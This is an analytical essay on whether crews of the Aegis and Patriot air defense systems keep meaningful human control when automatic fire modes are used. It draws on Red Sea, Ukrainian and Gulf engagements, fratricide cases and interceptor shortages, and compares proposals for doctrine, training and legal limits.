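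An off-watch radar technician on the *Carney*, quoted by NAVSEA, remembered hearing an order to clear the decks on October 19, 2023, followed immediately by the sound of missiles launching. Somebody evidently knew that a launch was coming, which fits a shot ordered by a person, but a crew might give the same order before unlocking the weapons in Auto-Special. The Navy released a photograph of the combat information center during that fight but blotted out the screens, according to Task & Purpose.

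Galluch had kept Auto-Special mainly for saturation attacks, and much of the Red Sea fighting may not have qualified. In one of the larger attacks, on December 26, 2023, the destroyer USS *Laboon* and carrier jets shot down twelve drones, three anti-ship ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles over ten hours. That averages one every 35 minutes, although some may have arrived together. A captain could have used Auto-Special for ballistic missiles alone and required approval for everything else. That would be sensible, but no public account confirms that a ship did it.

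### Drones, clutter and tired crews

Missiles were easier to identify than drones. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), an active-duty officer said that a missile coming out of Yemen at a known speed left little doubt about what it was. Drones "just act like airplanes", the officer said, and airplanes may be friendly. A captain could write a fairly safe automatic rule for missiles, but a rule broad enough to include drones would also include some aircraft.

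A former destroyer captain said that in doubtful cases the tactical action officer would "hook and look", meaning select an unknown track and work out what it was. The captain would have guessed that a track at 10,000 feet, flying toward the carrier at 340 knots, was an F-18. But if a drone was flying lower at the same bearing and range, the radar or the watch team could swap the two tracks. The Navy therefore trained people to check and query each track again, which the captain called "very, very hard" with fifteen aircraft, missiles and drones in the sky at once.

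Crews also had to agree on labels with other ships. The former captain said that a ship with the right authority can force an identity onto a track through the Link 16 network even if another ship disagrees. If a crew's active weapons statement depended on the "hostile" label, the computer might then act on a label the crew had rejected. This is an inference from how the network and the statements work, and the former captain did not describe such a case.

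The sandy air also produced long lines on the radar display that looked like something approaching at 780 knots, then vanished. Such a false track would pass the speed test in the invented statement B, and if the radar also gave it a low altitude and a course toward the ship, Auto-Special could fire at nothing. The former captain described the opposite risk for crews who got used to removing these tracks: "Sometimes you'll drop clutter so routinely that you could end up dropping a missile."

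Several officers described the strain of staying alert for months. One said the high stress lasted from when a ship entered the theater until it left. The former captain added that sailors who had trained together often moved to other jobs before the ship deployed. He also said ships' systems regularly went down, which fits what DOT&E found in tests of the Aegis displays and radar. Most of these officers were anonymous, and the former captain was following events from a distance. They all thought the crews had done well. Still, a tired crew has a reason to want more automation and is also less likely to notice when the automation is wrong.

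### What changed between attacks

The *Carney*'s crew changed its tactics during the deployment. Robertson said the targets were predictable enough for the ship to engage some of them with its five-inch gun, which saved missiles. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that Robertson also credited technicians ashore with supporting the ship. Neither account establishes whether the crew rewrote its doctrine statements.

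The Navy had changed such settings earlier, after missile attacks on its ships in the Red Sea in 2016. Filipoff recounts in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that its surface warfare development center updated the doctrines for Aegis and the SPY radar and sent teams to every deployed and soon-to-deploy ship with new recommendations for setting up the ships' combat systems.

The reason was that heat, humidity and sea conditions change how far away a radar can detect a target. Across twenty live-fire exercises, the range at which the SPY radar established a track varied by a factor of three to four. A missile flying at 300 meters per second takes 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometers but only 33 seconds to cover 10. A crew that tested its statements in good radar conditions could therefore find that the same statements left it a third of the time or less to react in the Red Sea.

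### Patriot crews in Ukraine

hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile* has one of the most detailed accounts by a Patriot operator. Dmytro, a 27-year-old former IT worker, sits at the console of a battery defending Kyiv. On his first combat shift, in May 2023, his crew shot down a Kinzhal, a fast Russian ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. He said the crew has no more than ten seconds from a warning to being ready to engage. They turn on the radar, switch it to search for ballistic missiles and find the target.

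"You've got maybe one second to think," Dmytro said, adding that sometimes the crew launches as soon as the system locks on. This sounds like semi-automatic mode, with an operator who presses the switch almost at once, but someone supervising the automatic mode for ballistic missiles might also say "we launch". If Dmytro did order the shots, he had time to react to a symbol but not to check it. The crew relied mostly on the earlier warning that ballistic missiles were coming and the fact that a friendly aircraft would not normally dive on Kyiv at that speed.

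Dmytro needed about a year of combat shifts to feel confident. He works 24-hour shifts with a day off after each, or about 4,400 hours on duty a year. That is close to the 5,000 hours of practice that Hawley and Mares cited for an entry-level expert, though he must have spent much of it waiting. He found raids hardest when they combined drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles from several directions, and he had no more than five seconds to turn and adjust the radar. A later upgrade lets the crew detect ballistic missiles earlier, which gives them a little more time.

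Euromaidan Press' *Patriot air defenses struggle to track Russia’s modified missiles* reported that Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said Patriot "operates in automatic mode" and has trouble with missiles that weave as they descend. In United24 Media's *Patriot systems intercept Russian ballistic missiles despite advanced evasion tactics*, Ihnat describes the system as automatically calculating the missile's path and the point of interception, which Patriot's computer also does in semi-automatic mode. He was most likely describing these calculations and not who orders fire, so his statement probably doesn't establish which mode Ukrainian crews used.

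### Two minutes at Al Udeid

On June 23, 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Most of the Americans had left, but about 44 soldiers stayed with two Patriot batteries, and Qatari Patriot crews fought alongside them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later called the defense the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history (Altman, 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*).

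Caine described a lieutenant of 25 or 26 as tactical director inside a vehicle, next to an operator who watched for early warnings. Outside, a launcher crew of five turned a key that gave the lieutenant control of the missiles. They then had about two minutes "to either succeed or fail". Turning the key resembles taking the launchers off standby in 2003, and its effect also depended on the mode, which Caine did not specify. He praised the soldiers for making "complex decisions" in seconds, which suggests they were ordering the shots, but a general praising soldiers in public might have said the same of either mode.

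Under the time budget given earlier, the technical steps would have taken about one of the two minutes, leaving the lieutenant roughly 60 seconds to decide. President Trump said that Iran fired 14 missiles. If all of them had been due at the same moment and one person had approved each engagement in turn, that person would have had about four seconds for each. Splitting the missiles between the two American batteries would have allowed about eight. The missiles probably did not all arrive together, and the crews had advance warning of what to expect, so they could have approved each engagement individually, but only very quickly.

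A person or the software also had to decide which missiles to ignore. Trump wrote that the defenders intercepted 13 missiles and let one go because it was no threat. David Shank, a retired Army colonel who once commanded a Patriot battalion in Qatar, described the general policy as "we're not defending dirt" in TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages*, meaning that defenders let a missile land if it is heading for empty desert.

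CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) announced on the day of the attack that the Patriot batteries had defeated it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base. If this was the missile that the defenders did not try to intercept, the prediction of where it would land was wrong, and the public record does not show whether a person checked that prediction.

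### Did Gulf crews leave Patriot on automatic?

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, was much larger. By May, air defenders from several countries had intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 attack drones, according to US Central Command figures in TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*.

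In the most specific claim about modes in this war, Kyiv Post reported that unnamed analysts thought the Gulf states' own crews often left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover, whereas Ukrainian operators stayed at their posts and controlled engagements manually. 112.ua, relaying another Ukrainian outlet, also wrote that systems in the Gulf frequently ran in automatic mode and that Ukrainians preferred manual or semi-automatic methods.

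Both reports appear to draw on the same story in The Times of London, about the roughly 200 Ukrainian advisers who went to Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so they are probably not independent. United24 Media's *Eight missile for one drone* dates that story to March 18. Advisers with Patriot experience would know the difference between the two modes, but they also had a motive to be harsh, because Ukraine badly wanted the missiles that the Gulf states were firing.

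The claim is unconfirmed but plausible, because a Patriot battery is a prime target and a crew sheltering from drones cannot operate the console. StrategyPage made the same claim about the battery in the 2003 F-16 incident, also without confirmation. If it is true of the Gulf crews, no one was at the console to stop a mistaken shot.

That would not mean American crews did the same, since the US Army reportedly no longer uses automatic mode. Shank, speaking four weeks into the war, described a human decision-maker who "ultimately directs a subordinate echelon to engage a specific target." But he had already retired and was explaining what an investigation into a missed intercept would examine. His remark is good evidence of how the Army is supposed to work, but weaker evidence of how any one crew fought.

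### How many interceptors for each missile?

Ukrainian and Gulf crews also differed in how many interceptors they fired per target. In Nawaz and Vela's interview *Retired Army colonel explains why Patriot missiles are so valuable*, Robert Hamilton said that Ukraine had received only about 600 Patriot missiles in four and a half years and had learned to use one per target. He had heard from returning Ukrainian specialists that some Gulf allies fired four to eight at a single ballistic missile. Shank estimated two to four for Al Udeid.

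A Ukrainian battery commander interviewed in Konyk's *One missile per target* (2026) was using single shots to defend power facilities. Litnarovych and Frolova, in *How Ukraine Uses One Patriot Missile Per Target to Stop Russian Ballistics*, call this a high-risk tactic that crews adopted because of the shortage, not doctrine. A serviceman in United24 Media's *Ukraine’s Patriot crews use one interceptor against ballistic missiles* said standard practice might call for two to four interceptors against some complex targets.

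The table shows what a crew gives up either way. It assumes that the crew has 100 interceptors, that each has a 70 percent chance of hitting (an invented figure), that misses are independent, and that there are always more missiles to shoot at.

| Method | Missiles engaged | Missiles destroyed | Share of engaged missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor each | 100 | 70 | 30% |
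| Two at once | 50 | 45.5 | 9% |
| Four at once | 25 | 24.8 | 0.8% |
| Eight at once | 12.5 | 12.5 | Less than 0.01% |
| One, then a second only after a miss | 77 | 70 | 9% |

Firing two interceptors at once might be right for a missile aimed at a city, since it cuts the risk that the missile gets through from 30 percent to 9. Going from four to eight barely reduces the risk and halves the number of missiles the crew can engage. Firing a second interceptor only if the first misses destroys as many missiles as single shots do and lets through no more than pairs do, but the crew needs time to see whether the first interceptor hit and to launch another.

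That need for time is a reason to use automatic fire when interceptors are scarce. If an operator spends 20 seconds approving the first shot, there may be no time left for a second, so the crew has to fire two at once to be safe. A faster first shot can save an interceptor by leaving time to fire the second only if the first misses. Dmytro's crew may rarely get that chance, because it has a second to think and can reach missiles only in the last stage of their fall.

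The scarcity of interceptors also gives commanders reasons to keep a person in the loop. Firing at a false track wastes interceptors, and the system wastes more of them if it is set to fire several at each track. The software also relies on people for information about how much interceptors will be needed later. Shank said that planners used models to predict the day each Patriot site would run out. A commander who learns that a resupply flight is late may want to save interceptors that night, and would have to change a setting or refuse some of the shots.

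Cheap drones make this choice harder. In the Moshe Dayan Center's *Exporting combat experience*, Ukrainian advisers criticize Gulf states for firing $3 million interceptors at Iranian Shahed drones worth about $70,000. Turse (2026) reports in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* that by July, Iran was attacking with a mix of drones and advanced ballistic missiles while American interceptors ran short. A rule that limited automatic fire to ballistic missiles would avoid most of this waste, provided the software correctly distinguished them from drones.

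No public source shows whether software or people chose to fire eight missiles at one target. The Ukrainian accounts mention automatic mode and heavy firing together, but Hamilton blamed the heavy firing on larger stocks and less experience. Either could lead people to order too many shots, or to set the system to fire too many, so switching to semi-automatic mode would not necessarily have saved missiles. In Patriot's original design, automatic mode included limits meant to save missiles.

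Coalition forces could not have kept firing interceptors at their initial rate. They fired about 225 a day in the first four days of the war, while the manufacturer had made 1.7 a day in 2025, according to estimates quoted by KQ2. CSIS estimates that the US stock of Patriot interceptors fell from about 2,300 before the war to 1,030 at the April ceasefire and roughly 800 in late July. The shortage also affected Ukraine. After a Russian raid that summer, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said his forces had shot down only one ballistic missile "simply because there are no interceptors", according to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026).

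### The explosion over Bahrain

Early on March 9, 2026, an explosion in the Mahazza neighborhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra reportedly injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) conclude with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot interceptor was passing over the damaged area at the time. They believe its low-altitude explosion caused most of the damage.

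The analysts' main evidence is a video filmed about a kilometer from a Patriot site near Riffa. It shows the exhaust trail of an earlier interceptor that climbed steeply. A second interceptor then launches on a much lower path to the northwest and disappears behind a building, and a bright flash follows 1.3 seconds later. The analysts matched its direction to the damaged streets and to a second patch of debris about 120 meters away, directly in line with the battery. They found no drone debris, which makes an Iranian drone a less likely cause. They attribute the battery to the United States because it had been there since at least 2009, whereas Bahrain received its own Patriots in 2024 and keeps them at sites with a different layout.

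The evidence that a Patriot interceptor exploded is strong, but it does not show which mode the battery was in. A video of a launch looks the same whether an operator or the software fired the interceptor. The low path alone also cannot show whether the interceptor was chasing a low target or had malfunctioned, or whether the crew tried to abort it. Investigators would need the battery's records to answer these questions.

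### The F-15s over Kuwait

On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters that were pursuing drones, according to Kyiv Post. A Ukrainian officer called it "clear negligence". Kyiv Post does not name the weapon, and Kuwait has other air defense weapons and fighter jets besides its Patriot batteries. Without an official account that names Patriot, the three losses can't be counted as Patriot fratricides or used as evidence about automatic mode.

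They do show that the conditions behind the 2003 accidents had returned, with friendly jets flying through airspace where nervous crews expected an attack. The official figures cannot be used to compare the rate of mistakes with the two fratricides in 11 engagements in 2003. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who oversees the Army's missile defense, said the Army's air defenders had neutralized more than 1,200 threats in the 2026 war. His total combines ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones, and covers several weapons, including Patriot and THAAD, a separate system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes.

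To compare the modes, researchers would need a record of each engagement that lists the mode, the number of interceptors fired, the seconds from first track to launch, and what the target turned out to be. They would also need records of the tracks that crews declined to shoot at. Some of this information may exist, since the *Vincennes*'s tapes let investigators reconstruct its shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in detail. But no public dataset records even which mode was on for each shot.

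## Does supervising an automatic mode amount to human control?

An operator who supervises an automatic mode can stop a shot but does not have to approve it. Whether that is human control depends on what a person has to do, and when. Scharre and the Aegis officers he interviewed hold that a captain can exercise control in advance, by writing and testing the rules the computer will follow. Hawley focuses on the moment of the shot and doubts that the operator knows enough to step in. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) set the highest standard, that a person should consider each attack before it happens.

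### Control set in advance

Scharre argues that Aegis automation captures the decisions of the people who fight with it, whereas Patriot's largely replaced them. In 2003, Patriot operators could choose among a handful of modes, but other people had written the rules for those modes years earlier, and the operators might not fully understand them. An Aegis captain approves the conditions for firing, has the crew test them against local traffic, and decides when to activate them.

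Captain Galluch said the goal is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". In Aegis's Auto-Special mode, the captain makes that decision when activating the doctrine statement, perhaps hours before the radar picks up the target. The captain can also reverse the decision with the key to the Fire Inhibit Switch, which blocks all launches.

An Aegis captain can tailor the firing rules to the expected enemy before deploying, but a Patriot crew apparently could not. This difference matters most when the standard rules don't suit a particular enemy, as with Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles in 2003. Scharre overstates the contrast, though, because Patriot units do enter the defended sites, zones and corridors that affect what the software does, and Aegis captains don't write the software that turns radar echoes into tracks.

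Control in advance can fail when a rule covers a case the captain didn't foresee, and better rules can reduce this risk but not remove it. If a rule meant for cruise missiles also matches an allied jet, as in the earlier example, the computer applies it to the jet even though the captain didn't want that. William Kennedy, who served on missile submarines and worked on reactor safety, told Scharre that automation may be more reliable than people in emergencies that designers can study beforehand. People have to handle the emergencies nobody planned for. A captain can plan for a missile attack much more easily than for every way a friendly pilot might end up in the wrong place.

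### An informed veto

Hawley wrote in 2017 that systems such as Patriot had been subject for roughly 20 years to a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems. Officials could say they met it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley would accept something closer to an informed veto as control. The operator has to stay alert through long quiet periods, keep track of the whole air picture, and understand the software well enough to recognize when it is wrong. He thinks people are so bad at this that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is "an unreasonable performance expectation". He places today's systems on a "dangerous middle ground", where the software is too unreliable to run without people, who cannot be counted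 on to step in when it fails.

Hawley accepts automatic mode against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, even though operators would then have the least chance of making an informed veto. His position is consistent if he treats whether people control the shots and whether to use the mode as separate questions. He seems to think that people mostly do not control individual shots in such an attack, but that a commander may still be right to accept this. Someone can therefore defend automatic mode as necessary without claiming that the operators are in control.

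### A considered decision on each attack

Bode and Watts, who study international politics, wrote their report for the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons. They cataloged the automated functions of 28 air defense systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons that serve as a last line of defense, eleven (including Patriot) protect a wider area, and six (including Aegis) defend against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts also examined five shootdowns, including those of Iran Air Flight 655 and of the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003.

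They set three conditions for meaningful control over an attack:

- The operator understands how the system selects targets and where it is known to fail.
- The operator understands the situation.
- The operator is able to scrutinize the system's choice instead of simply trusting it.

Bode and Watts want people to deliberate about the target before every attack, rather than just press a button because a computer recommends it. The operator must also be able to abort.

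They therefore take the unusual step of classifying a person who must approve a target chosen by software as on the loop, even though the system cannot fire without that approval. They do so because this person reacts to targets the machine suggests instead of helping to select them. They add that when there are only seconds to decide, approval can in practice become no more than a time-limited veto. The Tornado shootdown, in which a person probably ordered the shot, supports this second point. But if the operator does nothing, a system that allows only a veto still launches a missile, while one that requires approval does not.

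Bode and Watts argue that control has also come to mean less over time. In the Second World War, a naval gunner kept the enemy plane in the sights while a device corrected the aim. Supersonic aircraft and missiles later left people less time to react, so designers handed more of the work to machines. In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems in the catalog reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. As more states bought such systems, Bode and Watts say, a norm emerged that a small role for the operator was acceptable, though nobody had openly debated it.

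In 2014 Lord Astor told the British Parliament that a human must authorize weapons release even with Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect and fire at missiles by itself. In automatic mode, that authorization can hardly mean more than switching the gun on.

The catalog is good evidence that designers have automated more of the work, but weaker evidence of what crews do. A six-second response time shows how fast a system can act, but a crew may never use it that way. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and they warn that states keep their rules of engagement secret. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that with such sources "the operator's role in authorising a strike cannot be verified". Without seeing how crews use these systems, outsiders cannot be sure what norm the practice has created. The US Army's reported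 decision to stop using Patriot's automatic mode shows that a military can take back some of what it has delegated.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control, according to Bode and Watts. It reasoned that they work within tight limits, aim at munitions instead of people, and let a human override them. That argument is reasonable for a gun that shoots at incoming rockets, but it applies less well to Aegis and Patriot, because both can also engage aircraft with people aboard.

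### One missile, one aircraft and a mixed raid

Control in advance works fairly well for a single ballistic missile. Friendly aircraft don't normally descend toward a city at several times the speed of sound, so a rule to fire at anything that does is close to what the commander wants. The danger is a false or mislabeled track. In the earlier time budget, late detection left the operator 30 seconds, which is enough to stop a shot if another sensor shows nothing there. Without a second source, the operator could study the symbol for all 30 seconds and still not know whether the track is correct, so both the informed veto and the considered decision would fail more for lack of evidence than for lack of time.

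A single unidentified aircraft is the worst case for a rule written in advance, because an enemy aircraft and a lost friendly one can look alike. In the earlier example a person had about 230 seconds, so there is little reason to accept less than a considered decision. But the captain of the *Vincennes* had about 220 seconds, made the decision himself and was wrong. Bode and Watts attribute this largely to his crew's lack of situational awareness, so by their conditions he did not have meaningful control. That is fair, but their standard is hard to apply beforehand, because a captain who misunderstands the situation may feel just as sure as one who understands it.

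In a raid that mixes missiles and aircraft, defenders must choose where to focus operators' attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seven ballistic missiles and three aircraft are approaching, and that one of the aircraft is an allied jet whose transponder has failed. The software has classified all ten tracks correctly. The defenders have 60 seconds, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check one track carefully.

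| Arrangement | Tracks the operator can check in time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves every shot after a careful check | 4 of 10 | At least six tracks go unengaged |
| The software fires at one track every 6 seconds unless the operator vetoes it | 3 or 4 of 10 | The jet is safe only if the operator checks it before its turn |
| The software fires at ballistic missiles, and the operator approves shots at aircraft | All 3 aircraft | The jet is safe if the operator recognizes it |

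An operator who checks tracks in the order the software fires at them is too late to veto any launch. Checking the first track takes 15 seconds, and by then the software has fired at it and at the second. If the operator then checks the next track in line, the software fires at that one too before the check is finished. To stop a launch, the operator has to skip to a track far enough down the queue to be checked in time. Checking the aircraft first would help, but only if the software doesn't fire at them before the operator finishes.

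The third arrangement takes 45 of the 60 seconds. It applies a preset rule to the missiles and keeps a considered decision for the aircraft, so it draws on each account. I see no reason Hawley would object to it.

Aegis doctrine statements allow this division, as did Patriot's separate mode for ballistic missiles. The division still depends on the software to sort the tracks correctly.

### Is the Navy's practice safer than the Army's?

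Scharre describes the culture of Aegis crews as the opposite of the uncritical trust that Army researchers found in Patriot units after 2003. Kahn and colleagues also compare the Army and the Navy to show that organizations can use similar technology very differently. In their account, the Army relied more on the system's decisions and the Navy more on people's.

Part of the argument is about experience. The Navy entrusts automatic fire to captains with long experience of Aegis, but the decision in the Tornado shootdown was made by a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and get regular feedback on their performance, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. He added that the Army trained Patriot operators in a "sham environment" that was easier than combat. The Army also judged commanders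 by how many trained crews they had ready, so a commander who made the training harder risked looking less prepared.

Leadership also matters. Hawley called the Navy's Aegis leaders "absolutely paranoid" about another *Vincennes* shootdown. Bode and Watts report that a seven-year research project after the shootdown led to changes in the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

Scharre connects these habits to research on high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous and complex operations with very few accidents. Air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks are standard examples. Their people are highly trained, expect things to go wrong, and study near misses. The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, inspects critical parts throughout a submarine's life. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the program began, and as of 2003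 it had lost none that the program had certified. Scharre writes that lessons from SUBSAFE and carrier decks influenced how the Navy operates Aegis. Hawley agrees that such organizations exist but does not count Patriot units among them.

A submarine inspection, which can find a faulty valve before the submarine sails, is an imperfect model for air defense because nobody can inspect the aircraft that a crew will have to identify next month. Scharre recognizes much of this problem. High-reliability organizations learn from daily practice, but war differs from that practice and involves an enemy who looks for weaknesses, so he limits his praise of the Aegis community to "at least during peacetime". He also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of US nuclear weapons expecting to find high reliability but found a long series of close calls.

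Kahn and colleagues find a larger difference between the Navy and the Army than the documents in their CSET comparison support. They quote a Navy manual that urges sailors to train "until actions become almost second nature", which sounds rather like the "rote drills" for which an Army board criticized Patriot training. The difference narrows further because the same manual advises sailors to assume the worst about a silent contact, and because the Army's automatic "default" probably covered only ballistic missiles.

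The comparison is also uneven because Scharre compares the Navy of the 2010s, decades after its worst Aegis accident, with the Army of 2003, before it had learned from its own. The Army later made reforms, but fewer than Hawley wanted.

The two services also faced different risks. Patriot crews in 2003 were watching for ballistic missiles while many coalition aircraft were flying nearby. A ship on routine patrol usually has fewer friendly jets around it and keeps its weapons statements off, so the computer cannot fire by itself at the wrong target. A long record without such an accident may therefore show that the Navy rarely used automatic fire, which could be wise, but not that its crews supervise it well.

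It is also unclear how many engagements that record covers. Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like the *Vincennes* shootdown had happened in nearly thirty years, but he did not count the shots fired in that time. If Aegis crews had made mistakes at Patriot's 2003 rate of two in 11 engagements, they would still have had about a 37 percent chance of getting through five engagements without a mistake.

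The *Gettysburg* shootdown came a month after Kahn and colleagues published their report, during the most sustained combat Aegis ships had seen. Defenders of the Navy's approach could reply that the ship had trained too little with its strike group to meet the conditions for high reliability. That may be right, but it also means that being in the Navy does not guarantee a crew those conditions.

Newer figures are inconclusive. The *Carney* alone engaged Houthi weapons 51 times. Adding only the *Gettysburg*'s two mistaken shots puts the share of mistaken engagements at about 4 percent, compared with 18 percent for Patriot in 2003. But the Army's air defenders neutralized more than 1,200 threats in the 2026 war, and no fratricide by an American Patriot is publicly known, so by that measure the Army now looks better. Neither figure accounts for how many friendly aircraft were within range.

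Several of the Navy's practices make sense whichever service is safer. Testing rules against local traffic can reveal a bad rule before it does harm. Keeping automatic fire off until an experienced officer activates it limits how often a mistake is possible. The case for these practices is mostly reasoning, because nobody has published a comparison of crews with and without them.

### Settings between manual and automatic

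Aegis doctrine statements and Patriot's Weapon Safe control already provide some of the intermediate control that Hawley wants. But an extra setting gives operators one more thing to remember. In the F/A-18 shootdown, an officer who had lost track of the mode apparently ordered launchers to ready, which set off a launch. A safer design would keep "get ready" and "fire" as separate commands in every mode, so that readying a launcher could not fire it. Kahn and colleagues, who also studied accidents with Boeing and Airbus airliners, recommend keeping controls consistent across upgrades and telling experienced users clearly about any changes.

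Better information could help operators as much as better switches. Bode and Watts point to an upgrade of Crotale, a French short-range system, that added an infrared camera. Thales, which makes Crotale, claims the camera can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone when the radar shows only that something is there. This is a marketing claim, and a camera is little help against a target far beyond its range. But the camera does give operators evidence that doesn't come from the radar, and Patriot crews badly lacked such evidence in 2003.

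Little direct evidence shows that any of these changes prevents wrong shots. The Patriot tests after 2003 could not separate the effect of new controls from that of poor training. Hawley says there are few firm rules for dividing work between people and automation, so developers have to test prototypes with expert operators. A simulator trial could run the same raids with different settings and count the friendly aircraft shot down and the enemy missiles missed.

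### Certifying crews

Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand, and suggest that some users may need to requalify when the technology changes. Their main example is Tesla, whose drivers can receive new automated features through a software update without taking a test. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role. These crashes show the danger of having untrained people supervise automation, but not how much certification would help. Airline pilots hold demanding licenses, yet Scharre describes how the crew of Air France Flight 447 misunderstood their aircraft and crashed after its autopilot disengaged in 2009.

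Patriot crews already had to pass a certification in 2003, so the content of the test matters more than its existence. Hawley wants training built on "tough cases". A test would need quite a few of them, because a crew could pass a short test by luck. If a crew catches 60 percent of false tracks on average, it has a 13 percent chance of catching all of them in a test with four, but less than a 1 percent chance in a test with ten. The test must also include simulated attacks, or a crew could pass by never firing.

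Such a test would take time and fail more crews, so commanders have a reason to resist it as long as the Army judges them by how many crews they have ready. Hawley also warns that it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which operators most need to step in. Bode and Watts regard strict training as necessary but "not a panacea", because even a skilled operator may have too little time or information.

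### Rules for use

In April 2026 ARI, an American policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that have too little time to wait, so it would probably exempt Aegis and Patriot in the situations where crews most want automatic fire.

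The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to reach even a minimal understanding and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, whose task was simpler than identifying a radar track. ARI also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation. If so, five seconds is too short, although ARI presents it as a bare minimum, not as enough for good judgment.

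A minimum delay is technically possible, since Patriot's original automatic mode had an adjustable override time. The public record does not show how often crews used it or whether it ever prevented a wrong shot.

Bode and Watts want more than a delay and would write their three conditions into international law. Applied strictly, these conditions would probably forbid Auto-Special in the saturation attacks for which Aegis crews reserve it, because nobody could deliberate about each target. A state that expects such attacks on its ships is unlikely to agree. It might accept a narrower rule that allows automatic fire at missiles for a limited time and requires a person to make a considered decision before any shot at an aircraft.

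Any of these rules would be easier to judge if militaries disclosed more about how they use automation. Watts points out that the United States has already told a UN expert group which functions were automated in C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, and what its operators did. A similar account of Aegis and Patriot could explain who may turn on automatic fire, against which kinds of target, and for how long, without revealing ranges or speeds. Investigators would still need access to the classified records to check whether crews follow those rules in combat.
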